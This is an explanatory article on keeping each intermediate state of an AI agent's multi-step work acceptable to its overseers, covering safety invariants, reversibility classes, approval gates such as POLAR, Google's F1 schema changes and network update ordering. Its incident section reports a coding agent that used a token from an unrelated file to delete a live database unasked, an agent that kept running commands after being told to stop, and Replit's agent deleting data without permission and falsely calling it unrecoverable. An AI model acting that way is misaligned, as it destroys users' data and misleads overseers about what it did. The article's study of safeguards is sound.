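# Keeping every intermediate state of an AI agent's work acceptable to its overseers

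## The problem: acceptable at every step, not only at the end

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, which are software functions for actions such as reading a file, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, which excludes chatbots that only return text. Only some tool calls have an external effect, which is a change outside the agent's own memory and workspace, such as a sent email, a payment or a deleted record.

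An agent works under an overseer, the person, organisation or automated reviewer entitled to permit or forbid what the agent does. Overseers usually describe a task by its end result, such as having customer records on a new server or a flight and hotel booked for a traveller. The agent gets there one call at a time. When only some of the steps have taken effect, the world is in an intermediate state that perhaps nobody described. That state must also be acceptable to the overseer, even if the final state is good.

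Other people and programs have to live in the intermediate states. Computer networks give a clean case. When an operator changes the routing rules on many devices, the devices switch over at different moments, and for a while traffic can run in circles or vanish, although the old and new configurations are both correct. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives the condition for a safe rollout as

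$$\forall t \in [0,T]: \; I(x_t) = 1,$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the network at time $t$ and $I$ equals 1 when every required check passes (traffic arrives, separate networks stay separate, no loops). A condition like this, which must hold in every state of a specified set, is an invariant.

An agent may also get stuck or be interrupted by its overseer halfway through a task, so any intermediate state might turn out to be the final one. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer, each through a different service. The first service times out, leaving it unclear whether the invoice exists. If the agent starts again, it may bill the customer twice, and if it gives up, it leaves legitimate work undone. In the October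 2025 text of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told agents to prepare for a failed plan or an abrupt shutdown before taking irreversible steps, by saving the current state, trying a dry run and writing down how to reverse what they did.

Some of an agent's actions have lasting effects that it can't undo. If it sends a message by mistake at step three, the message is still in people's inboxes after step ten. Zhu and colleagues note that a final state can look correct even when the agent has taken an extra irreversible action, so an overseer who checks only at the end can miss the damage.

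Formal definitions of a safe plan therefore put conditions on each step as well as on the final state. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) counts a plan of $n$ actions as safe only if each action $a_i$ satisfies a process constraint in the state $s_{i-1}$ where the agent takes it, and the last state $s_n$ satisfies a separate constraint. Computer scientists call "nothing bad ever happens" a safety property. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the standard definition: every run that violates the property starts with a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a run that satisfies it. The requirement that every state along the way be acceptable fits this definition, because a later good state doesn't remove an earlier bad one from the run.

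### What an overseer approves

A claim that something is "acceptable" must specify who accepts it and what they are accepting. An overseer can approve an action, a plan, a state or a history, and approving one of these doesn't determine whether the others are acceptable.

Deleting a table of customer records is harmless when a checked copy exists and a disaster when none does, so approval to delete it means little unless the overseer knows which situation the agent is in. Asking about every action also wears people out. OpenAI's 2025 text warned that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything, and proposed agreeing on a scope for the whole task. In its example, a user lets an agent book a trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. The user is approving something close to a plan, which covers the states they foresaw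 when agreeing to it but gives little guidance on those that follow a failed step.

An overseer can approve of a state, such as one complete set of records on the new server, without approving of its history, the steps that led to it. Suppose two agents both end with that complete set. One compared the copy with the original before deleting the original. The other deleted the original without checking, and the copy was good only by luck. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates an agent's whole run, counts a run as unsafe if the agent even once skipped a mandatory check before a destructive operation or executed steps in the wrong order.

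What an overseer approves can also differ from what they would have approved with better information. A state is approvable if an overseer who knew the relevant facts would have permitted it, whether or not anyone asked. An overseer who permits a deletion while wrongly believing that a backup exists has approved an action that leads to an unapprovable state. An agent can also pass through many approvable states without asking about any of them.

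AI developers already write rules in these terms. Anthropic instructs its Claude models to avoid actions that those in charge have "explicitly prohibited or would prohibit if asked". Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report on the 29 October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes an agent with standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000. The agent must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. An overseer who knew about the problem might well refuse that payment, despite having approved such payments in general.

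Relying on what an overseer "would have permitted" could let an agent substitute its own guess for the overseer's decision. Anthropic limits this by asking Claude to follow its principals' current wishes, rather than conclusions they haven't yet reached, and to check in when uncertain. Approvability is likewise best read as what the overseer would approve if they knew more facts but kept the same values. It also matters who may relax the standard. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec moved the control of side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the change but allowed that it might make little difference in practice.

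### What it takes to undo an action

A bad intermediate state matters much more if the agent can't get out of it. Most of the actions discussed below fall into three classes, and Zhai and colleagues give examples of each.

- A reversible action has an effect that another available action undoes exactly. The agent creates a file and can delete it again.
- A compensable action has no exact undo, but someone can make its effect good at a cost. The agent books a ticket and can cancel it for a fee.
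- An irreversible action has an effect that nobody can undo or make good at an acceptable cost. The agent deletes unique data that has no backup.

Purely reading a file or a database needs no undoing, so Zhai and colleagues give such actions a class of their own.

Whether an action is reversible depends on which ways of undoing it are available to the agent. Classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, calls an action reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an agent working among other people: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Posting a public message fails the third condition once anyone has read it,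 because readers still know what it said after the agent deletes it.

Software can always reset an agent's memory to an earlier point, because that memory is data, but the reset doesn't undo what the agent has done in the world. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint, the saved copy from which agent software restarts after a fault, brings back the agent's memory but doesn't unsend an email or reverse a remote update.

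Even a perfect restoration can do harm. Waghmare and Sufi ran tests in which an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work. When both edits touched the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict unresolved. "Return to the starting state" is a poor definition of safety when other people keep working, because a state that was acceptable an hour ago may not be acceptable now.

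A tool's name doesn't reliably show which class it belongs to, either. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. They use five levels, with an extra one between compensable and irreversible for changes whose recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort. They classed 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. These labels were drafted with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI assistance, the new rating matched the draft in only 75 cases and was more severe in 67. The labels are therefore weak evidence of how many tools are dangerous, though the mismatches are somewhat better evidence that careful people can disagree about what "undo" covers.

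Zhai and colleagues prove that if an agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. The result seems sound, though it follows almost directly from the definitions. They draw useful advice from it, which is to provide tools whose effects someone can undo or make up for, or to put the irreversible steps later.

### Counting the states

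A small model can make precise the question of how much freedom an agent has to postpone steps. Suppose a task consists of $n$ actions, each of which happens exactly once, and the state of the world depends only on which actions are complete. There are then $2^n$ possible states, one for each subset of the actions. Work starts at the empty subset and finishes at the full one. An order of work adds one action at a time, so it passes through $n+1$ of these states. The order is acceptable if every prefix of it, from no actions to the complete list, leaves the world in an approvable state.

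Consider an agent that moves customer records to a new server. It has four actions: copy the records, verify the copy against the original, delete the original, and notify the customers of the move. That makes 16 subsets and $4! = 24$ orders. Copying must come before verifying, since otherwise there is nothing to verify. Verifying must come before deletion, because an unchecked copy may be incomplete, and before the notice, because the notice may otherwise send customers to faulty records. Here is what a person would find if the agent stopped at various points:

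| Actions complete | What the person finds | Approvable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original records, as before | Yes |
| Copy | The original, and a copy of unknown quality | Yes |
| Copy, delete | Only a copy of unknown quality | No |
| Copy, notify | Customers directed to records that nobody has checked | No |
| Copy, verify | Two good sets of records | Yes |
| Copy, verify, delete | One good set, and customers who don't know where it is | Yes |
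| Copy, verify, notify | Two good sets, and customers who know about the move | Yes |
| All four | One good set, and customers who know about the move | Yes |

The remaining eight subsets all break one of the rules, so 6 of the 16 states are approvable. Only two of the 24 orders pass through approvable states at every step: copy, verify, delete, notify; and copy, verify, notify, delete. All 24 end with the same four actions complete, so an overseer who checked only which actions were complete at the end could not tell the two good orders from the 22 bad ones.

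The choice between the two remaining orders depends on the overseer. Notifying customers first keeps the original records in place while they adjust, but it also means holding two sets of personal data for longer. If the notice includes a statement that the old records are gone, the agent has to delete them before sending it, which leaves only one order.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats each action as a single step, but copying a million records can stop at record 600,000, and after a timeout like the one in Zhu and colleagues' invoice example, the agent doesn't know which actions are complete. The model also assumes that verification succeeds and that customers add no records between the copy and the deletion. Verifying changes no record, yet the state must include "verified" to distinguish a careful deletion from a reckless one. A list of completed actions is not enough when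 approval depends on the order in which things happened or on where a piece of data came from.

Finding an acceptable order can also be difficult because there are so many possibilities. Ten actions have 1,024 subsets and 3,628,800 orders. An agent that looks only one step ahead may pass through states its overseer would approve and still reach a dead end. Such dead ends resemble the states that *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) calls unsafe because no policy starting from them can guarantee avoiding failure.

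### When no order works

Sometimes no order of actions keeps every state acceptable. Suppose an agent handles a house sale for a firm that must protect both the buyer and the seller. It can take two actions: pay the buyer's money to the seller, and transfer the title deed to the buyer. The states before and after the sale are acceptable. But paying first leaves the buyer with neither money nor house, and transferring the deed first leaves the seller in the same position, so neither order is acceptable.

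Escrow solves the problem by changing the set of actions. The buyer deposits the money with a neutral third party, the seller deposits the signed deed with the same party, and the third party releases both together once it holds both. If the deal collapses after one deposit, the third party returns what it holds. While the buyer waits for the deed, the money is now in escrow rather than gone, and both sides can accept that intermediate state. There are now three actions with eight subsets, five of which are approvable: nothing done, either deposit alone, both deposits, and everything done. Two of the six possible orders work, because the deposits can come in either order as long as the release comes last.

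The overseer can approve the new state because a deposit in escrow can be reversed, or compensated for if the escrow holder keeps a fee, while a payment straight to the seller might not be. Some risk remains, because both sides now depend on the escrow holder to be honest and to release the money and the deed in a single step. If it can pay the seller and then fail to deliver the deed, the buyer can still end up with neither the money nor the deed. Escrow is worth using when its holder is easier to trust, or to hold to account, than the other side of the sale.

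The two examples illustrate most of what designers can do. They can order the steps, as in the records move, if an acceptable order exists. They can hold some steps back until the others are safe, as escrow does, but this causes delay and requires a trustworthy holder. They can let the agent act and undo the effects if something goes wrong, but this works only for actions that can be reversed or compensated for, and outsiders may see the effects before they are undone. They can also shape the agent's aims in training, for instance by penalising it for closing off options or by rewarding only steps that an overseer approves. An agent with the right aims would verify the copy before deleting the original even if nothing outside it enforced that order, but the overseer has to rely on the training having worked.

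## A database deleted in nine seconds: the PocketOS incident

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own on 29 April. Both accounts reproduce the command that deleted the database, so there is little doubt about what the agent did, but Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault.

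### From a credential problem to an empty volume

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, where developers try out changes away from the live system, when it ran into mismatched credentials. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and Crane could have taken over from there.

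The agent instead set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage on which Railway keeps a customer's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave control over the rest of his Railway account. The agent had not yet changed anything in the account, but an overseer who knew what the token could do would already have objected.

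The agent then sent Railway a single request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier. Railway's servers immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database. This also deleted the backups stored there, as Railway's documentation had warned. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

A gate holds an action until some condition is true or an overseer permits it. There were at least five places for one:

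| Before this step | Possible gate | What the reviewer would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts to repair the credentials | The agent stops and asks Crane | The proposed repair is a deletion |
| The agent uses a token from an unrelated file | Cursor blocks credentials from outside the task | The token can delete volumes as well as edit domains |
| The agent sends the request | Cursor holds destructive commands | The identifier belongs to the live volume, and the backups are on it |
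| Railway accepts the request | Railway asks the account's owner through another channel | The request comes from an agent with a task in the test environment |
| Railway erases the data | Railway waits, and notifies the owner | The live service has just lost its database |

Crane was the natural reviewer, but he lacked some of these facts. He writes that he had no idea the token could delete anything, so he might well have agreed if the agent had asked to use "the domain token". Showing him the exact command wouldn't have helped much either, because it identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb". The delay in the last row requires the least from a reviewer, who doesn't have to foresee the damage because the outage makes it obvious while there is still time to cancel.

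Railway already had such a delay in its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, described how it worked. Only an administrator could delete a volume, after a second login check if the account had one. Railway then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours, during which they could cancel. But the code in the post deleted a volume immediately if a request didn't ask for the delay, or if details such as the user's identity were missing. It could have refused requests with missing information instead. The API command that the agent used had no delay.

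### How much PocketOS lost

Techzine reported that PocketOS could not recover all of its data from the previous few months. That matches Crane's first account, which he wrote while the company was running on the three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

The later reports of a recovery are right. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". The claim that all the data was recovered relies on Railway's statement, but Crane had just spent days publicly attacking Railway and had good reason to dispute the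 claim if it were false.

This is because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab also says that the command made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Crane could not find or use the off-site copies himself.

Recovering the data could not undo the weekend's disruption, for which the people affected could at best be compensated. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payments company, kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

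The recovered data presumably had to be combined with whatever the firms had entered over the weekend, but neither Abdelwahab nor Tom's Hardware explains how PocketOS did this. Simply restoring Friday's database would have erased the weekend's work, as happened to the second writer's edits in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Railway delays deleting the backups too, and Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's permissions. The delay works regardless of which agent sends the request or what its instructions are. It can cause minor confusion. In August 2026 meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, reported a fault on Railway's forum because a "deleted" volume was still listed. The deletion had worked, but the success message didn't mention the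 waiting period, so the customer kept repeating the command.

### The agent or the permissions

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, and Crane had added safety rules of his own. He was also paying for Anthropic's flagship model, which answers the objection that he should have used a better one. He lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which Cursor's agent kept running commands after a user told it not to run anything.

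When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it's weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model writes its explanation afterwards and can make it plausible whether or not it's accurate. The reply is more useful for a rule the agent quoted in it, which forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a disk through a hosting company isn't a git command. The spirit of the rule was clear enough, but a rule that lists forbidden actions by name will leave some out.

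A commentary on Mondaq argues the opposite, that the AI is not the villain. It points instead to a token with too much power, no confirmation before deletion, backups stored in the same place as the data, and no human approval for irreversible commands. Any contractor with the same access could have made the same mistake, and security engineers have known the remedies for decades. The commentary wrongly calls the request "unauthenticated"; Railway's servers accepted it because it carried a valid token. The token proved that the sender held Crane's credentials but did not show whether Crane wanted the deletion.

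The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that the easiest way to create one produced the broadest kind. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented this deletion. But Crane thought his token worked only for domains, and none of the token types Abdelwahab lists is limited by operation.

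The permissions explain why a bad guess reached the live database, but not why the agent was guessing. The better place for a fix is Railway's system, because a delay or a narrow token doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. But the comparison with a contractor also raises questions about the agent's conduct, since a company would want to know why its contractor had searched unrelated files for a password and deleted a disk that nobody had asked him to touch.

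### The same command can be permanent or not

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, another agent had made the opposite mistake, claiming that a reversible deletion was permanent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a database without permission and told him that nobody could restore the data. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, said that the agent had hallucinated this. Replit used checkpoints to reverse the deletion, then changed the agent so that it searches Replit's documentation for accurate information.

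The PocketOS agent underestimated how permanent its action would be, an error that leads agents to act when they should ask. Replit's agent overestimated the permanence of its action, which can persuade people to abandon data they could have recovered. The PocketOS agent later made this second error too, when its explanation called the deletion the most irreversible action possible, though Railway then reversed it.

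Neither agent could have told from the command's name whether a deletion could be undone. Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to restore a volume deleted in the dashboard, but could not restore one deleted through the API. Recovery also depends on how much time has passed. In the forum thread *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway employee told a customer whose project had disappeared in May 2026 that it could not be recovered, and explained that the dashboard allows 48 hours to restore a project.

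Recovery also depends on which layer of the system the command acts on. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad described losing a company's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same. The reply was that the safeguards against deleting volumes didn't apply because the volume was intact, and that Railway couldn't reverse individual database commands without backups the customer had made. In July 2026, denseflux complained in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* of a similar loss caused by Railway's own agent. Railway's automated support answered that the company couldn't restore data after "user-initiated actions", including those its agent took for the user.

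Whether a message or a payment can be undone depends on facts outside the system. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

### POLAR: searching for a way back

The planning definition of a reversible action fits in one equation. Write $\gamma(s,a)$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and use the same notation for a sequence of actions $\pi$. Then $a$ is reversible in $s$ if some $\pi$ gives

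$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),\pi)=s.$$

Whether the PocketOS deletion was reversible depends on whose actions may appear in $\pi$. It was irreversible if only Crane and his agent can act, but reversible if Railway's staff can too. The definition also doesn't account for how long $\pi$ takes, so a weekend without bookings counts the same as a second without them.

*POLAR* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down what would undo it and gives the entry a confidence weight $w$ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores $w$. An inverse that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds in the current database and 0 otherwise. If someone can only compensate for the effect, at a loss $\ell$ such as a cancellation fee, the score is $w(1-\ell)$. Using up something irreplaceable or affecting the outside world scores 0.

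Before each call that would change something, the software searches these entries for a complete undo sequence and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

It refuses the call if it finds no undo sequence or if the score is below 0.80. With $w=0.95$, a booking with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and goes ahead, while one with a loss of 0.20 scores 0.76 and is refused. An overseer can read the proposed undo sequence before the agent acts, which is more informative than "allowed" or "blocked".

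The researchers tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran six models, with 150 attempts for each combination of model, business and safety method, and measured the average task reward. The gate raised the reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two that scored highest without the gate lost 0.07 and 0.12.

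In the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 because the gate blocked its attempts to process returns of delivered goods 150 times. The gate blocked them because the entries listed a return as an effect on the outside world. But an irreversible action can be exactly what the user asked for, and customers are often entitled to return what they bought.

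Even the airline gains may not come from the search for an undo sequence. In a further test on one small model, the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline's entries contained none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method, though the two gains were measured against separate baseline runs. Apparently, a weak agent that makes many wrong changes can do better when it is prevented from making most changes. *POLAR* acknowledges this and adds that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

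The method has two more weaknesses. The gate never runs the undo sequence to check that it works. And if the person who writes the entries forgets an outside effect, the gate may approve a call because the listed inverse appears to undo everything.

### Reversibility classes: declaring what an undo needs

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Their classifier adjusts a tool's class to the arguments of each call and assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise. The standard gate refers any call classed R2 or higher to an overseer. An operator can lower a call's class by saving the earlier state first, but only if the software confirms before the call that the copy exists. If the copying fails, the higher class applies again. Saving a copy doesn't lower the class of a disclosure.

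The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules. The expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the code follows the rules, not that the rules are correct. In more informative tests, Waghmare and Sufi carried out an action and then tried to undo it. They tried only a couple of cases of each kind, but that is enough to disprove a claim that an undo always works.

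Saving a version of code in git is one example. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge with another version was pending, it lost the record of that merge. When a colleague had saved a later version, it removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

The results of closing a browser tab varied even more. When the tab was reopened, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich editor. The draft register puts every tab closure in class R3, for effects that are hard to recover from, but no single class fits all these results.

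Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where a gate would have requested approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have caught 18 of these actions. Their gate, which also checks for outgoing calls after the agent has read data, would have caught all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. All 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A replay also can't show whether the overseer would have made the right decision.

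Neither method would have been enough by itself in the PocketOS case. The agent deleted the volume with a raw web request from a command line, so there was no named tool to look up. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier would treat the request as R4 and ask, if command-line calls passed through it, but it would also ask about every harmless command it didn't recognise. A *POLAR* entry could mark the deletion as reversible if a backup exists somewhere else, but someone would still have had to check. Railway did have a backup, but Crane learned this three days after the deletion.

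## Changing a live database in an order that never breaks it

Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to stop a harmful step. Engineers can sometimes go further and choose steps that are all harmless, even while people keep using the system. Google's engineers did this for F1, the database behind AdWords, the company's advertising service. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) explains the method and proves that it works.

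About 1,500 F1 servers in five data centres read and wrote the same stored data. Each server kept its own copy of the schema, the description of the database's tables, columns and indexes. Google's teams changed the schema every week, but F1 had no reliable list of running servers, so the engineers couldn't switch them all at once. They couldn't take the database offline either, because any downtime cost Google revenue. So for a while after each change, some servers used the old schema and others used the new one.

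### How adding an index corrupts data

An index is a set of extra entries that lets a database find rows quickly by the value in a column. Suppose engineers add an index of customers by city in one step. One server has loaded the new schema, and another is still using the old one.

1. The updated server adds a customer in Leeds, along with an index entry that points to the customer's row.
2. The outdated server deletes the customer. Its schema contains no index, so it leaves the entry in place.

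The index now lists a customer who no longer exists, and a search that reads only the index will return them. Rae and colleagues call such leftovers orphan data. If the outdated server instead adds a customer, it creates no index entry, so the updated server misses that customer when it searches by city. Both errors remain after every server has loaded the new schema.

Neither server has malfunctioned, and each schema works if every server uses it. Rae and colleagues call the change too abrupt because the old servers' schema doesn't include the index, while the updated servers rely on it completely.

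### The invariant

The notation $d \models S$ means that the stored data $d$ is consistent with the schema $S$. Rae and colleagues define consistency in seven clauses. The two that matter most here require every index entry to point to an existing row, and every row to have an entry in each index that is in full use.

Any correct operation keeps the data consistent with the schema of the server that performs it. During a change from $S_1$ to $S_2$, the data must stay consistent with both. Rae and colleagues therefore accept a change only if every operation $op$, performed under either schema, satisfies

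$$(d \models S_1 \text{ and } d \models S_2) \implies (op(d) \models S_1 \text{ and } op(d) \models S_2).$$

The old schema needs protection even though the servers will soon stop using it. A server still using it can mishandle data that doesn't fit, as when one deleted the customer but left the entry, and this damage remains after the old schema is gone.

The condition also keeps the proof short. With 1,500 servers that each use one of two versions, there are $2^{1500}$ possible mixtures, far too many to check. The engineers only have to check that each operation preserves the invariant, because then any sequence of operations does too, whichever servers perform them.

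### Four states and a backfill

To meet this condition, F1 puts a new index through two intermediate states:

$$\text{absent} \to \text{delete-only} \to \text{write-only} \xrightarrow{\text{backfill}} \text{public}$$

The state determines what a server does with the index:

| State of the index | When the server adds a row | When it deletes a row | When it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Adds no entry | Leaves any entry | Ignores the index |
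| Delete-only | Adds no entry | Removes the entry | Ignores the index |
| Write-only | Adds an entry | Removes the entry | Ignores the index |
| Public | Adds an entry | Removes the entry | Uses the index |

The engineers wait until every server has reached one state before they move any to the next. The servers are therefore in at most two neighbouring states at any moment, so the engineers have three pairs of states to check.

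**Absent and delete-only.** No server adds entries to the index, so a server that ignores the index leaves no stale entry behind when it deletes a row. No server searches the index either, so an empty index does no harm.

When some servers are delete-only and others are write-only, the write-only servers add index entries for new rows. Both kinds remove a row's entry when they delete the row, so no entry points to a missing row. A delete-only server can still add a row without an entry, which leaves the index incomplete, but no server reads the index yet.

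**Write-only and public.** Before this step, the engineers run the backfill, a background job that adds the missing index entries for existing rows. They have to wait until every server is write-only, because a delete-only server could add a row without an entry after the job had passed that part of the table. The job skips any row that a user has changed since the job began, and the engineers can safely stop and restart it. Once the index is complete, servers in both states keep it complete, so the public servers can rely on it.

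Both intermediate states are necessary. If the engineers skipped delete-only, a server in the absent state could delete a row but leave behind the index entry that a write-only server had added, as in the Leeds example. If they skipped write-only, a delete-only server could add a row without an index entry, and a public server searching the index would miss it. To remove an index, the engineers go through the states in reverse and delete its entries while every server is delete-only.

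### At most two versions

The proof covers only neighbouring versions, so a server that falls two versions behind can corrupt data. F1 prevents this with leases, which let a server use a schema for a limited time, typically several minutes. The server renews its lease by checking the current schema in the shared storage, and shuts down if it can't. The storage system also rejects any write that arrives after the lease on its schema has expired.

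The engineers publish at most one new schema per lease period, so they know that each server either uses one of the two latest schemas or cannot write, even though they don't know which servers are running. Rae and colleagues could have allowed three schemas at once, but they thought it would complicate the proof for little benefit.

The method makes changes slower, and a typical change takes 10 to 20 minutes even without a backfill. Rae and colleagues examined 19 schema changes over about ten weeks and found that while a change was in progress, the median write took 179 milliseconds instead of 107, and the median query took 3.5% longer. The engineers accepted these delays so that they could change a critical database with no downtime.

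### Two rules that no order can satisfy

F1's engineers could add intermediate states to the schema. Computer network operators face a similar problem when they reroute traffic, but they sometimes have to use only the steps they already have.

*Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with three filters, which must block remote logins by guests and unknown users but allow them for students and staff. At first, filter 1 does all the blocking and filter 2 handles the students. The operator wants filter 2 to take over the guests. If filter 2 starts blocking before the students have moved off it, it blocks their logins too, and if the guests move to filter 2 before it starts blocking, their logins get through. The only order that works is to move the students to filter 3, wait for filter 2 to finish with the packets already on their way so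 that no student logins are blocked, turn on blocking at filter 2, and then move the guests there.

In other networks, no order works. Ludwig, Rost and colleagues (2014) prove this in *Good Network Updates for Bad Packets* with an example of five switches, A to E. Packets now travel through A, B, C, D and E, in that order. The operator wants them to travel through A, D, C, B and E instead. Switch C is a firewall. No packet may travel in a loop or reach E without passing through C.

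Both routes obey both rules. To get from one to the other, the operator must change A, B, C and D, and any of these could go first:

| First change | Route after the change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sends packets to D | A, D, E | Packets skip the firewall |
| B sends packets to E | A, B, E | Packets skip the firewall |
| C sends packets to B | A, B, C, B, C, ... | Packets loop |
| D sends packets to C | A, B, C, D, C, ... | Packets loop |

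In the earlier subset model, the four changes give 16 states, and only the first and last obey both rules. Sending several changes together doesn't help, because the switches may apply them at different times.

The operator could follow either rule if it were the only one. The order B, C, D, A never creates a loop. The order D, C, A, B never lets a packet skip the firewall, as long as the operator waits for packets still travelling from A to B to arrive before making the last change. If the overseer cares more about the firewall, the second order may be good enough. Ludwig and colleagues note that a short-lived loop may trap few packets, and that networks can discard packets that have travelled too long. They also give a method, WayUp, that always follows the firewall rule and needs only four rounds of changes, but may create loops. It requires an estimate of how long packets can take to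 cross the network.

Reitblatt and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving each packet a version number. The operator first installs the new configuration on the inner switches, alongside the old one, and then sets the edge switches to stamp incoming packets with the new number. Each packet then follows either the old route or the new one from start to finish. They prove that any rule about packets' paths that holds for both configurations also holds throughout the change, which covers both rules in the five-switch example.

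Like escrow in the house sale, version numbers work by adding new actions and states. In *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates*, Foerster, Schmid and Vissicchio (2016) point out that version numbers require each inner switch to have memory for an extra rule wherever its old and new rules differ. They consider this a fundamental limitation of the technique.

### How hard it is to find an order

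*Transiently Consistent SDN Updates* (2016) notes that an operator who only has to avoid loops on a route can always do so by changing one switch at a time, starting nearest the destination and working back to the source. The task is harder when the operator wants to finish quickly or has to obey several rules.

Much of this research concerns NP-complete problems. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult. *Transiently Consistent SDN Updates* proves that it is NP-hard to find the largest group of switches that can change together without risking a loop.

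Finding the fastest schedule is also hard. When an operator moves traffic from one path to another, it is easy to tell whether two rounds of changes are enough, but NP-complete to tell whether three are. For routing trees, in which many sources share a destination, *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees* (2026) proves that even the two-round question is NP-complete. The question remains NP-complete when the operator already has a safe three-round schedule.

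When an update must follow both the loop rule and the firewall rule, the operator may not be able to tell whether a safe order exists. Ludwig, Dudycz and colleagues (2016) prove in *Transiently Secure Network Updates* that deciding this is NP-hard. They also consider a weaker loop rule, which ignores loops that new packets can't reach, but it doesn't make a safe order possible in any case where the strict rule allows none.

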